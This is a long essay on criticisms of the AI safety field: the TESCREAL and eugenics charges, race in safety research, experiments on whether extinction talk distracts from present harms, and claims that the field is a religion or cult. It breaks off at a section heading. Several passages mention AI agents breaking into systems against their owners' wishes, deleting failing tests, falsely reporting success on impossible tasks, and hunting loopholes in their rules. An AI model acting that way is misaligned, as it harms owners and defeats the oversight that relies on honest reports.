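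Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that engineers can test a system with a specific purpose but not an undefined one like AGI. For example, a hospital can check a program that translates discharge notes by comparing its output with a human translator's. Nobody could write a comparable set of checks for a system meant to do everything. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* adds that the builders of AGI don't agree on what it is.

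Developers can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make nerve agents, but they can't test every use. Many safety researchers would accept that, and Yudkowsky wants governments to ban large training runs. Gebru and Torres want companies to build systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose instead of AGI. Yudkowsky is closer to them than to Andreessen on whether anyone should be building AGI now.

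### Objections to the bundle

The obvious difficulty for the TESCREAL label is that Torres applies it to both Andreessen, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky, who wants it stopped. Brennan asks whether such a label is informative. Knowing that it applies to someone doesn't help predict whether they want Congress to limit computing power.

Torres answers that doomers and accelerationists share the goal of utopia and disagree only about the odds of reaching it, and says that effective altruists and effective accelerationists hope for "more or less identical" futures. Torres is partly right. Andreessen hopes that AI will cure all diseases and take people to the stars, and even put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. The label helps explain why both camps came to see AGI as so important. But people who share a hope for the distant future can still disagree about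 what companies should be allowed to do next year, and most of the political dispute is about that.

The label's scope also varies. Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone linked to more than one of them. Someone who gives to malaria charities because of effective altruism and reads LessWrong would count under the later definition, even if they had never heard of cosmism and didn't want to live for ever. Bostrom's views on intelligence are weak evidence of what such a person believes.

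Another objection is that a movement can inherit a word or a question from eugenicists without inheriting their doctrine. Forced sterilisation took a choice away from people, while most transhumanists want to give people more choices. The starting point of the lineage is also disputed. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins long before Galton, with the ancient human desire for new capacities and with prehistoric burials. Bostrom is a transhumanist, so he had an obvious reason to choose this more flattering history.

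Gebru and Torres reply that their case rests on present attitudes as well as ancestry. They argue that an obsession with IQ goes back to the first eugenicists, and that prominent members of the movement still support Charles Murray, an American writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. This would be a stronger argument than the genealogy if these attitudes were as common as Gebru and Torres say. But quotations that they selected from leading figures can't show how common the attitudes are. To show that they are "pervasive", Gebru and Torres would need something like a survey comparing members' opinions with those of similar people outside the movement.

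Many safety researchers hold none of the seven views. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome like human extinction. A person can want governments to halt AI and still reject the transhumanist future, as Williams does in calling on humanists to lead the campaign.

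Gebru and Torres allow for this. According to Globaia's notes on their paper, many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and the claim is about what drives the race to AGI. That makes the claim more plausible and narrower. It concerns founders, funders and their hopes, and nobody can use it to judge whether a particular safety researcher's experiment is sound or whether a warning is true.

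### Race in safety research

In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro instead counted what safety researchers publish. They drew on Gebru and Torres and on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he were all of humanity. They reasoned that, if so, safety researchers who talk of protecting humanity will overlook harm to Black people. They stated beforehand what would count against their hypothesis, such as research on race growing alongside safety research at the main machine learning conferences.

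Researchers used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 per cent) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 77 of the 4,226 ethics papers named these communities, but at that rate about 40 safety papers would have done so.

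Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The model had to classify a paper on social bias in chatbots as ethics unless the paper dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced models. Many papers about race therefore could not count as safety papers, which lowers the figure of eight. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and offer a better measure, the words that researchers use. Of the 254 papers in the sample that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. A second language model also classified 96 per cent of those 254 papers as focused on race.

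Their comparison of how often each field mentions harm is less informative. Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. But the model was told not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm, so an abstract about preventing an engineered pandemic might not count, even though a pandemic harms people.

The most telling cases are papers about tools meant to make AI safer. Several found that filters for removing abusive language, or alignment training itself, harmed racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. A filter might, for instance, mark an ordinary sentence in that dialect as abusive. Although these safety measures hurt people they were supposed to protect, the papers presented the harms as questions of ethics, so a safety researcher who reads only safety papers could easily miss them.

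Most of the documents in which AI developers say when they will restrict a model have a similar gap. They cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but set no threshold for racial discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, Nvidia and Cohere.

None of this shows that eugenics caused the omission, though Silva and Oduro say the lineage is "more than a metaphor". The numbers would be much the same if two fields had divided the work between them. Most safety papers in the sample were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them, and such papers rarely name any group of people. Only 28 of the 2,182 dealt mainly with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or keeping control of AI systems. That surprised Silva and Oduro, and it makes the published research look much less apocalyptic than the movement Gebru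 and Torres describe.

### Why extinction might crowd out other concerns

The complaint about distraction is older than ChatGPT. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in 2022 worried that vivid stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing problems. In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive.

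A House of Lords committee held a similar view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The article considers even this view too narrow for poorer countries. It gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were causing harm before modern chatbots existed.

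Critics cite longtermist arithmetic as a reason to expect AI safety to distract from present harms. Torres cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> digital lives, or 10<sup>50</sup> expected lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−20</sup>) would then save an expected 10<sup>30</sup> lives. By comparison, even the 1.3 billion people now living in poverty hardly count. Bostrom once described disasters that humanity survives as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

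People who warn about extinction also sometimes publicly rank it above other dangers. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but someone arrested because a facial recognition program misidentified her may reasonably want the problem addressed now.

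These remarks show what some people think matters most. Whether the remarks make others neglect present harms is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for voters, researchers and legislators.

### The experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on voters. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through the survey company Prolific and balanced by sex and political ideology. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

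The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

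Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated what AI was likely to cause or be capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

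The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and chance alone would make three or four of those look significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the table gives the *p*-values they adjusted for multiple tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
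|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
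| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the seven measured effects on views of those harms would be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the margin of error was about 0.3 points either way, so any true fall is unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points.

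Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two kinds of harm similarly for impact.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The design supports her wording better, because participants could give everything a high rating, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose what goes on the front page. Participants also read only five headlines, while real news coverage goes on for years. But a strong tendency to forget about bias and job losses should have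 shown up to some degree in samples this large.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) later provided less direct evidence in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people to learn how to get the public involved in AI policy. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more readily over lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They did not test whether one worry displaces another, but if warnings about extinction move the public so little, they are unlikely to be displacing its other worries.

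### Researchers and regulators

The experiments measured public concern, so they could not detect whether attention to rogue AI takes research money or legislators' time away from present harms. Money and time are limited in a way that survey ratings are not. A committee can't spend the same hour on both rogue AI and biased hiring software, and a funder can care about both problems but still give most of its money to one.

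Silva and Oduro's counts offer some evidence that safety research did not shrink ethics research overall. As safety papers multiplied, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or from about 4.6 to 6 per cent of all accepted papers. Ethics papers focused on race roughly quadrupled, from 17 to 69, while the total number of accepted papers nearly tripled. But at the machine learning and language conferences, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 per cent, while that of safety papers reached 6.4 per cent. Nobody knows how much ethics research there would have been if safety research had stayed small, and a count of papers doesn't show who had better funding or more influence.

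The critics' best evidence about governments is that some official bodies have narrowed their work. The British institute dropped bias when it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the 2026 edition of the international report left out bias and privacy. But Bengio and his colleagues left those subjects to other bodies, and the British change came three days after Vance's Paris speech against AI regulation. Trump's campaign against DEI had already begun by then, and it gave American officials a reason unrelated to extinction to avoid work on racial bias. Critics who blame talk of extinction for the neglect of such work would need to separate the effect of that talk from the effect of politicians who reject work on both bias and extinction.

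## The view that AI safety is a religion or a cult

Gebru and Torres explain AI safety by its origins, while other critics say it has become a religion or a cult. Critics who call it a religion usually mean that people in the field have retold the Christian story of the end of the world with a machine in God's place. Those who call it a cult mean that leaders have too much power over members and that some of them abuse it. The first charge is about belief and the second is about conduct. Evidence for one does little to support the other, because a group can hold strange beliefs and treat its members well, or bully them without having any creed.

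### Superintelligence as a god

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the comparison before most people had heard of AI safety. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he finds three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the apocalypse. The writers feel alienated from the world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect people to receive purified bodies to live in it. He sees the same elements in popular science books about robots and AI. Writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were frustrated by the limits of the body and hoped to escape them by copying human minds into machines.

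Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, also attributes the spread of such hopes in Western countries to the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs already pervasive there. This causal claim is harder to establish, because people can arrive at similar stories separately and can wish to avoid death without any Christian influence.

Geraci was writing about people who looked forward to these machines. Critics who apply his reading to AI safety replace the hope with fear. Superintelligence becomes a god who may be angry, extinction becomes the day of judgement, and alignment becomes salvation. In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) apply a similar reading to AI research as a whole. They write that AI can be seen as a millenarian project, one that awaits a total transformation of the world, because its ultimate goal of matching human intelligence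 always seems to lie in the future. However, few people call fusion research millenarian, even though fusion power has also seemed to lie in the future for decades.

The closest match to religion is a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong member named Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare would have a reason to punish anyone who knew it might exist but didn't help create it, because fear of punishment would make people build it sooner. It might even torment digital copies of the dead forever. Some readers said they had heard the same idea in Sunday school, and others compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. Yudkowsky banned the topic from the forum, saying it had psychologically harmed some readers, though he also hoped the argument was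 false.

The usual warning about AI doesn't involve a machine that rewards the faithful and punishes everyone else, as Roko's does. In the Book of Revelation God's victory is certain and believers share in it, whereas Yudkowsky expects a badly built superintelligence to kill believers and doubters alike. Alignment would save people only if the engineering worked. Many people who warn about AI also express more doubt than a creed would allow. According to Duncan, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above one in ten. That is terrifyingly high, but he may well think survival is more likely.

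Some critics aim the religious comparison mainly at the people building AI. Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), published in the week of Trump's "hoax" posts, describes a "cult of AI" whose members expect "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings" to solve all of humanity's problems. On this view, building such beings quickly is a moral duty. Like Goertzel's cosmists, believers hope to merge with the machines and expect the resulting "posthumans" to succeed our species. Her main example is Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX used the promise of such machines to attract investors to its stock market listing in June 2026. She fears that billionaires with these beliefs will make most people superfluous and replace democracy with oligarchy.

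Maréchal's essay includes people who warn about extinction under the acronym TESCREAL, which covers rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, among others. She knows some of her colleagues find the acronym off-putting and offers substitutes, such as the writer Adam Becker's "ideology of technological salvation". Brennan quotes Torres calling TESCREAL "a new, secular religion" with a heaven that people create for themselves.

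Maréchal is right that some powerful people talk this way, but most arguments for AI safety don't depend on a machine being all-knowing. For example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without being all-knowing or all-powerful.

### The Berkeley solstice

Some rationalists have deliberately built something like a church. In his history of the community, Duncan describes the Secular Solstice of December 2025, where almost 500 people filled a Berkeley concert venue to reflect on whether humanity might soon die out. There were readings, a live band and a choir of 28. The chandeliers went out one by one as the songs and speeches moved from the distant past towards the future. At the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the room, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it."

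Arnold, who grew up between Catholicism and atheism, held the first version in 2011 for 19 friends in a New York apartment, with oil lamps and lightsabers. He intended it as a general humanist holiday. It has since spread to other cities and become the rationalists' main festival. Arnold now helps run LessWrong and the Berkeley campus where the community meets, and he has described his role as that of a "village priest". By 2025 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 per cent. He arranged a gathering round a firepit after the event to help people cope with the evening.

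The ceremony Duncan describes is better evidence for the religious reading than any analogy between a computer and God. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 84 per cent of those who answered the question said they held no religious views, but people don't need a god to share a ritual, a story about humanity's place in the universe and a way to face death. Someone whose friends, holidays and sense of purpose all depend on a forecast will also find it harder to change their mind about it. But nothing in Duncan's account suggests that anyone was pressured to attend.

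### From hypocrisy to coercion

Torres published a long article in December 2025 arguing that effective altruism is a dangerous cult, and made the argument again the following September. The later article concentrates on the gap between how the movement's leaders live and how they say they live. Its main example is Sam Bankman-Fried. William MacAskill had lunch with him in 2012 and persuaded him to "earn to give", which means taking a lucrative job to donate more. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of spreading the story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, although he had private jets and a $35 million penthouse.

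MacAskill also told a television audience that he gave away half his income. Torres objects that MacAskill didn't mention a budget of up to $10 million for promoting his book, a figure Torres attributes to a whistleblower at a public relations firm. The umbrella body of the Centre for Effective Altruism bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about $18.5 million. Torres says it did so secretly and compares the movement's leaders to televangelists. "Secretly" is a little too strong, since The New Yorker mentioned the purchase in August 2022, but many members seem to have learned of it only that December.

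These are serious complaints about honesty, but they aren't yet evidence of control over members. A politician who pretends to live simply is a hypocrite, but not necessarily a cult leader. Members demanded an explanation for the manor on the movement's own public forum, which is some evidence against control.

The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* says the manor cost £15 million, which it estimates could have saved 3,458 lives through malaria prevention, at about £4,300 each. It contrasts the leaders' privileges with members whose "spark slowly fades". It also cites a 2023 Time investigation that reported sexual harassment and abuse in the community, including in a group house. The article says it is hard to take in all these stories without thinking "cult".

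The magazine's list also includes polyamory, which many people in the community practise. Adults can have several partners without harming anyone, but harassment and abuse are wrong whether or not the community is a cult.

Duncan's longer list includes a Harry Potter fan fiction that drew in recruits, psychological workshops that former participants call coercive, and a splinter sect that people have linked to six deaths. He argues that this history matters because the subculture's former members now staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that fund them, and are asking the public to trust them about humanity's future. That is a reasonable basis for examining their conduct closely. But the items differ greatly in seriousness, and a novel that gets people interested in probability isn't sinister just because it is listed alongside a killing.

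### The Zizians

The splinter sect is a small group around Jack LaSota, also known as Ziz. Outsiders call its members Zizians, a name LaSota rejects. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes them as bright young computer scientists with seemingly radical views on AI, gender and the treatment of animals. They came out of the rationalist scene but had turned against much of it by 2019, when police arrested LaSota at a protest outside a rationalist organisation's retreat.

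The first of the six deaths came in 2022, during an attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California. Lind survived, but Emma Borhanian, a member of the group, died. Prosecutors charged two other members, Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack. On New Year's Eve that year, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, died in a shooting at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 Lind was killed, and prosecutors charged a member, Maximilian Snyder. Days later a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a member, Felix Bauckholt, died in a gunfight during a traffic stop in Vermont. Prosecutors accuse Bauckholt's companion, Teresa Youngblut, of firing first. She has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty.

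In June 2026 prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (ABC News, 2026) reports that she denies it and has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself. The district attorney doesn't think she acted alone. He also said there was still no "smoking gun", according to *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* (Barmann, 2026).

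Authorities call LaSota the group's leader, but they have charged her with gun, drug, trespassing and obstruction offenses, not with any of the killings. Her lawyers say she denies that she and her friends formed a cult. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, November 2026) reported that she would represent herself against the federal gun charge. In the Vermont case, Youngblut's lawyer had by July waited 18 months for the prosecution's evidence and received only part of it, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026).

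Six people, including two members, died in events connected with the group, but it isn't yet established that the group murdered them. The other four were a landlord, a married couple and a border agent, which doesn't suggest a quarrel about AI. The case is weak evidence about AI safety research. It's more relevant to the rationalist community, which attracted some very troubled people and encouraged them to take unusual arguments seriously and act on them.

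### Criteria for high-control groups

Scholars of religion mostly avoid the word "cult", because people often use it for any small religion they dislike. Researchers who study coercion ask how a group treats its members, whatever it believes. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed people whom the Chinese Communists had put through "thought reform" in the 1950s, later named three marks of a cult: members come to worship a charismatic leader, the group uses coercive persuasion on them, and the leader and an inner circle exploit them.

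A leader has charismatic authority when followers obey because they think he has exceptional gifts. Among the rationalists, Yudkowsky comes closest to having this authority. He founded the forum, wrote much of what its members read, and could ban a topic with a single post. But he wants governments to stop large training runs, and many people from the same community work for the companies that carry them out. Effective altruism has several prominent figures but no single leader, although MacAskill greatly influenced Bankman-Fried's career.

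Lifton broke coercive persuasion down into eight practices, and the evidence on them is uneven:

- **Control of information and contacts:** Rationalists and effective altruists argue in public, and anyone can read their critics. Yudkowsky's ban in 2010 was an exception, and it failed, since it helped to make the Basilisk famous. Shared houses and employers may still narrow whom a member talks to.
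- **Staged experiences:** Lifton meant events that leaders plan but members take for spontaneous or providential. The Solstice has a printed-programme kind of openness about being theatre.
- **Demands for purity:** Effective altruists pledge at least a tenth of their income, and some feel guilty about the rest. The pledge has no legal force.
- **Confession:** The workshops are the likeliest place to find it. To judge them, one would need to know what the leaders asked people to reveal and what happened to those who refused.
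- **Doctrine beyond question:** Members dispute the central claims constantly, including how likely a catastrophe is.
- **Loaded language:** Both movements have a thick jargon, and critics say "alignment" itself can shut down thought.
- **Doctrine over personal experience:** The members whose "spark slowly fades" may have overridden their own needs for the cause. A few descriptions can't show how common this is.
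- **Deciding who deserves to exist:** Effective altruists generally hold that strangers' lives count as much as their own, which is close to the opposite.

Lifton also coined the phrase "thought-terminating cliché" for a stock expression that ends an argument. *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (2026) applies it to people who hope to solve alignment, build a superintelligence and let it run the world for our benefit. If asked whether humans would be powerless in such a world, they can answer that an aligned AI would care about human agency, so an AI that left people powerless wouldn't be aligned. They can answer any other objection the same way. The essay compares this to saying that politics only needs the right dictator, who would then choose the right successor.

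The criticism is sound when "aligned" means "good in every way", but not when it means that an AI pursues what its developers or users intend. A tyrant's perfectly obedient AI would be aligned in this narrower sense, so people who use the word this way can't claim that alignment settles who should hold power. The essay attributes the first, utopian meaning to "tens of thousands" of very influential people but doesn't explain where the number comes from.

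The Time investigation is the most serious evidence of exploitation. It meets Lifton's standard only if leaders committed the abuse or protected those who did, since harassment also occurs in universities and banks. Bankman-Fried did exploit people, but they were mainly his exchange's customers.

The Zizians seem to fit the criteria better. They had an alleged leader and lived apart from other people, and by the time of the Maryland arrests they were living in trucks. Zajko had been estranged from her parents for a year when they died. But several members deny the prosecutors' account. *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026) reports that Daniel Blank's lawyer has tried to separate him from the others, and that a judge released him on bail in February 2026 on condition that he live alone.

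### Replies and unanswered complaints

Defenders of AI safety can reply to the charge about belief that the structure of a story doesn't settle whether it is true. A doctor who warns of a plague and offers a vaccine also speaks of doom and rescue. Even Geraci has to discuss the technology to dispute the forecast. *Engineering Prophecies* mentions the poor record of prophetic books, but it also argues that a program able to answer someone's email would still be a long way from a godlike machine. Evidence about technology can confirm or refute that claim.

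The field also publishes results that outsiders can check. A researcher can give an agent a hundred impossible tasks, count how often it falsely reports success, and see whether a new training method lowers the number. If it doesn't, the method has failed, even if everyone believed in it. This reply is stronger for experiments on existing systems than for forecasts about superintelligence, which nobody can test in the same way beforehand. A better reply about the forecasts is that people in the field openly disagree. Hubinger and Arnold give very different odds, and there is disagreement about whether anyone should build a superintelligence at all.

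Many people who work on AI safety never belonged to the communities that Duncan and Torres describe. For example, a graduate student in Shanghai who studies corrupted training data may never have heard of the Solstice.

These are good replies to the claim that the whole field is a cult, but they don't answer the people who say someone harmed them. The harassment that Time reported, the workshops that participants called coercive and the misleading stories about Bankman-Fried's modest life would be just as bad if every forecast about AI came true. Pointing to researchers who never joined the community doesn't answer these complaints either, because they come from people who did.

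The overlapping ties Duncan describes make these complaints harder to deal with. In a small community, a woman's employer, landlord, funder and friends may all know the man she accuses, and she could lose both her job and her home by reporting him. Organisations can reduce that risk without anyone changing their mind about AI, by sending complaints to outside investigators and barring people from deciding on grants to their partners or housemates.

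## How the field answers

People who work on AI safety answer their critics in several ways. Some say the problem is technical, so it doesn't matter who noticed it first. Others deny being effective altruists, defend effective altruism, or attack it themselves. Still others think the field needs a new name, fewer opinions about other subjects, or many more supporters. Nobody speaks for the whole field, and the answers often undermine each other.

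### A technical problem with a political half

In July 2024 Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which replies to the objections he had met in a year of debates and doesn't mention effective altruism. He mainly argues that companies are racing to build AGI although nobody knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend. He writes that the people who tell him not to worry can't describe a way to reliably control even the general-purpose systems of the time.

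Bengio explains the difficulty by comparing an AI to a team of lawyers. Suppose a developer gives an AI a goal and some safety rules in ordinary language. If the AI can't easily reach the goal within the rules, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, much as a company's lawyers search for the most profitable reading of a tax law. It will tend to find readings that follow the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but Bengio doubts that people would get many such chances with a system cleverer than the lawyers. An engineer of any political views could dispute this, for example by showing that better training makes models follow the purpose of their rules as well as the wording.

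Critics also compare worrying about AGI to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite penalty is decisive. Bengio answers that the median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent, which isn't tiny, and that many of the disasters he fears are finite. Some people ask him to keep quiet about catastrophe so that present harms get more attention. He replies that hardly anyone tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of child labourers.

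Only half of the problem Bengio describes is technical. He calls the other half the coordination problem, or "the politics of AI", and his proposals for it include treaties, company boards with members from civil society, and chips that run only approved code. He writes that if people could coordinate perfectly, they could agree not to build dangerous systems, and solving alignment would not be strictly necessary. A critic could therefore accept all his technical claims and still object to his politics. He also relies on the precautionary principle, which Andreessen blames for the loss of nuclear power. He remarks that accelerationist arguments often come from very rich people with money at stake. Sacks makes a similar appeal to motive against safety advocates.

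David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a related argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He called it "demonstrably false" that talk of extinction is a corporate publicity stunt, because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He allowed that the companies' chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thinks they really are scared of what they are building. Krueger is right about the dates, but they also fit the argument of Gebru and Torres, who trace the concern to transhumanists from before the companies existed. To answer them as well, he would need to argue that the concern's origins don't matter.

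### Separating AI safety from effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have mostly answered by playing down their connection to effective altruism. In the 2025 Wired interview, Daniela Amodei called effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the constitution for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization".

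A post on the EA Forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, lists reasons to doubt this account. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the movement's giving pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Amodei also wrote a guest post for GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and shared a house with its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is now married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic. The post's writer thinks Anthropic could say that many of its staff are motivated by the movement's principles without having to call itself an effective altruist organisation. The writer argues that being evasive about facts anyone can check makes the company harder to trust when the stakes are higher.

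An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though much less so than the movement's own organisations. That description is probably fair. The employee added that it is hard to look good when a journalist searches your old statements for the most hypocritical one.

There is little sign that the distancing has worked. Curi and Caputo reported that the adviser who wrote the White House memo named both Amodeis as builders of the movement anyway. On the left, Torres calls Dario Amodei one of the very first effective altruists. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, the journalist Shultz (2026) writes that some of the staff made rich by the stock market listing are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight". The denials did not remove these critics' original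 complaint and gave them a second one, about honesty. The distancing may have reassured customers or investors, but nobody seems to have measured that.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, makes a similar complaint about how Anthropic discusses the danger itself. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he writes that the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, and that Amodei changed the subject to what Jacob Coxon had meant by resigning. Coxon rejected Amodei's explanation almost immediately.

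Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, also distinguishes the movement from AI safety. He told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He said AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment, but global health has received much more of the money for many years. The EA Forum post lists Robinson among Anthropic's ties to the movement.

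Robinson's point about money is about the share of effective altruism's funding that goes to AI safety. It leaves open how much of the field's funding comes from the movement. Suppose, using invented figures, that the movement's donors gave $700 million to global health and $300 million to AI safety, and that AI safety's whole budget was $400 million. AI safety would get 30 per cent of the movement's money, but the movement would supply 75 per cent of the field's. Robinson could then be right about effective altruism while a critic was right that AI safety depended on it.

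Many people are quietly dropping the effective altruist label. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, another EA Forum post, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. They feel that the movement led them to the right problem but is no longer useful, and that a niche ideology would hinder the large political alliances they want. The writer considers this a dangerous path. Some of them have presumably changed their minds about effective altruism and can reasonably stop using the name. But those who keep the same beliefs, friends and funders will look to a suspicious reader as if they are hiding something.

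### Defending the movement

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks effective altruists should defend themselves openly. In 1972 he argued that anyone would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even at the cost of a pair of shoes, and that people in rich countries constantly pass up comparable chances to save lives through cheap measures such as malaria nets. The argument helped inspire the movement's founders. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) answers the Defense Department's slogan about "Americanism". He says that effective altruists, guided by evaluators such as GiveWell, have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. He contrasts this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid.

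Singer says the movement warned a decade ago that AI systems might not follow people's wishes, and that the recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have proved it right. He adds that he is not a doomer and believes AI can go well.

The malaria figures are a strong reply to the memo's line about shrimp and families, but they are irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous. The movement's record on AI is more relevant, but the break-ins confirm only that agents sometimes act against their owners' wishes, a much weaker claim than that they might kill everyone. Singer also helps his opponents by wrongly defining "misaligned" as an AI's propensity to want to destroy humanity. In the field's usual sense, an agent that deletes a failing test is misaligned too, so his definition makes ordinary research sound as apocalyptic as the critics say it is.

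Singer's defence is also openly partisan. He mentions Trump's poor approval ratings and tax cuts for the wealthy, and advises the administration to spend less time attacking others before the midterms. Readers who already dislike Trump may enjoy this, but it helps anyone who wants to portray effective altruism as part of the opposition. Singer also cites The Economist's finding that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it, but many of them may have learned about the ideas because they found them attractive.

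*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that the movement should neither fade away nor go back to global health and animals. It calls for work on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including the concentration of human power, AI persuasion and the welfare of AI systems. The work on concentrated power might appeal to critics on the left, though the work on AI welfare would give the memo's author more to say about "digital minds".

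### Attacking the movement from inside the field

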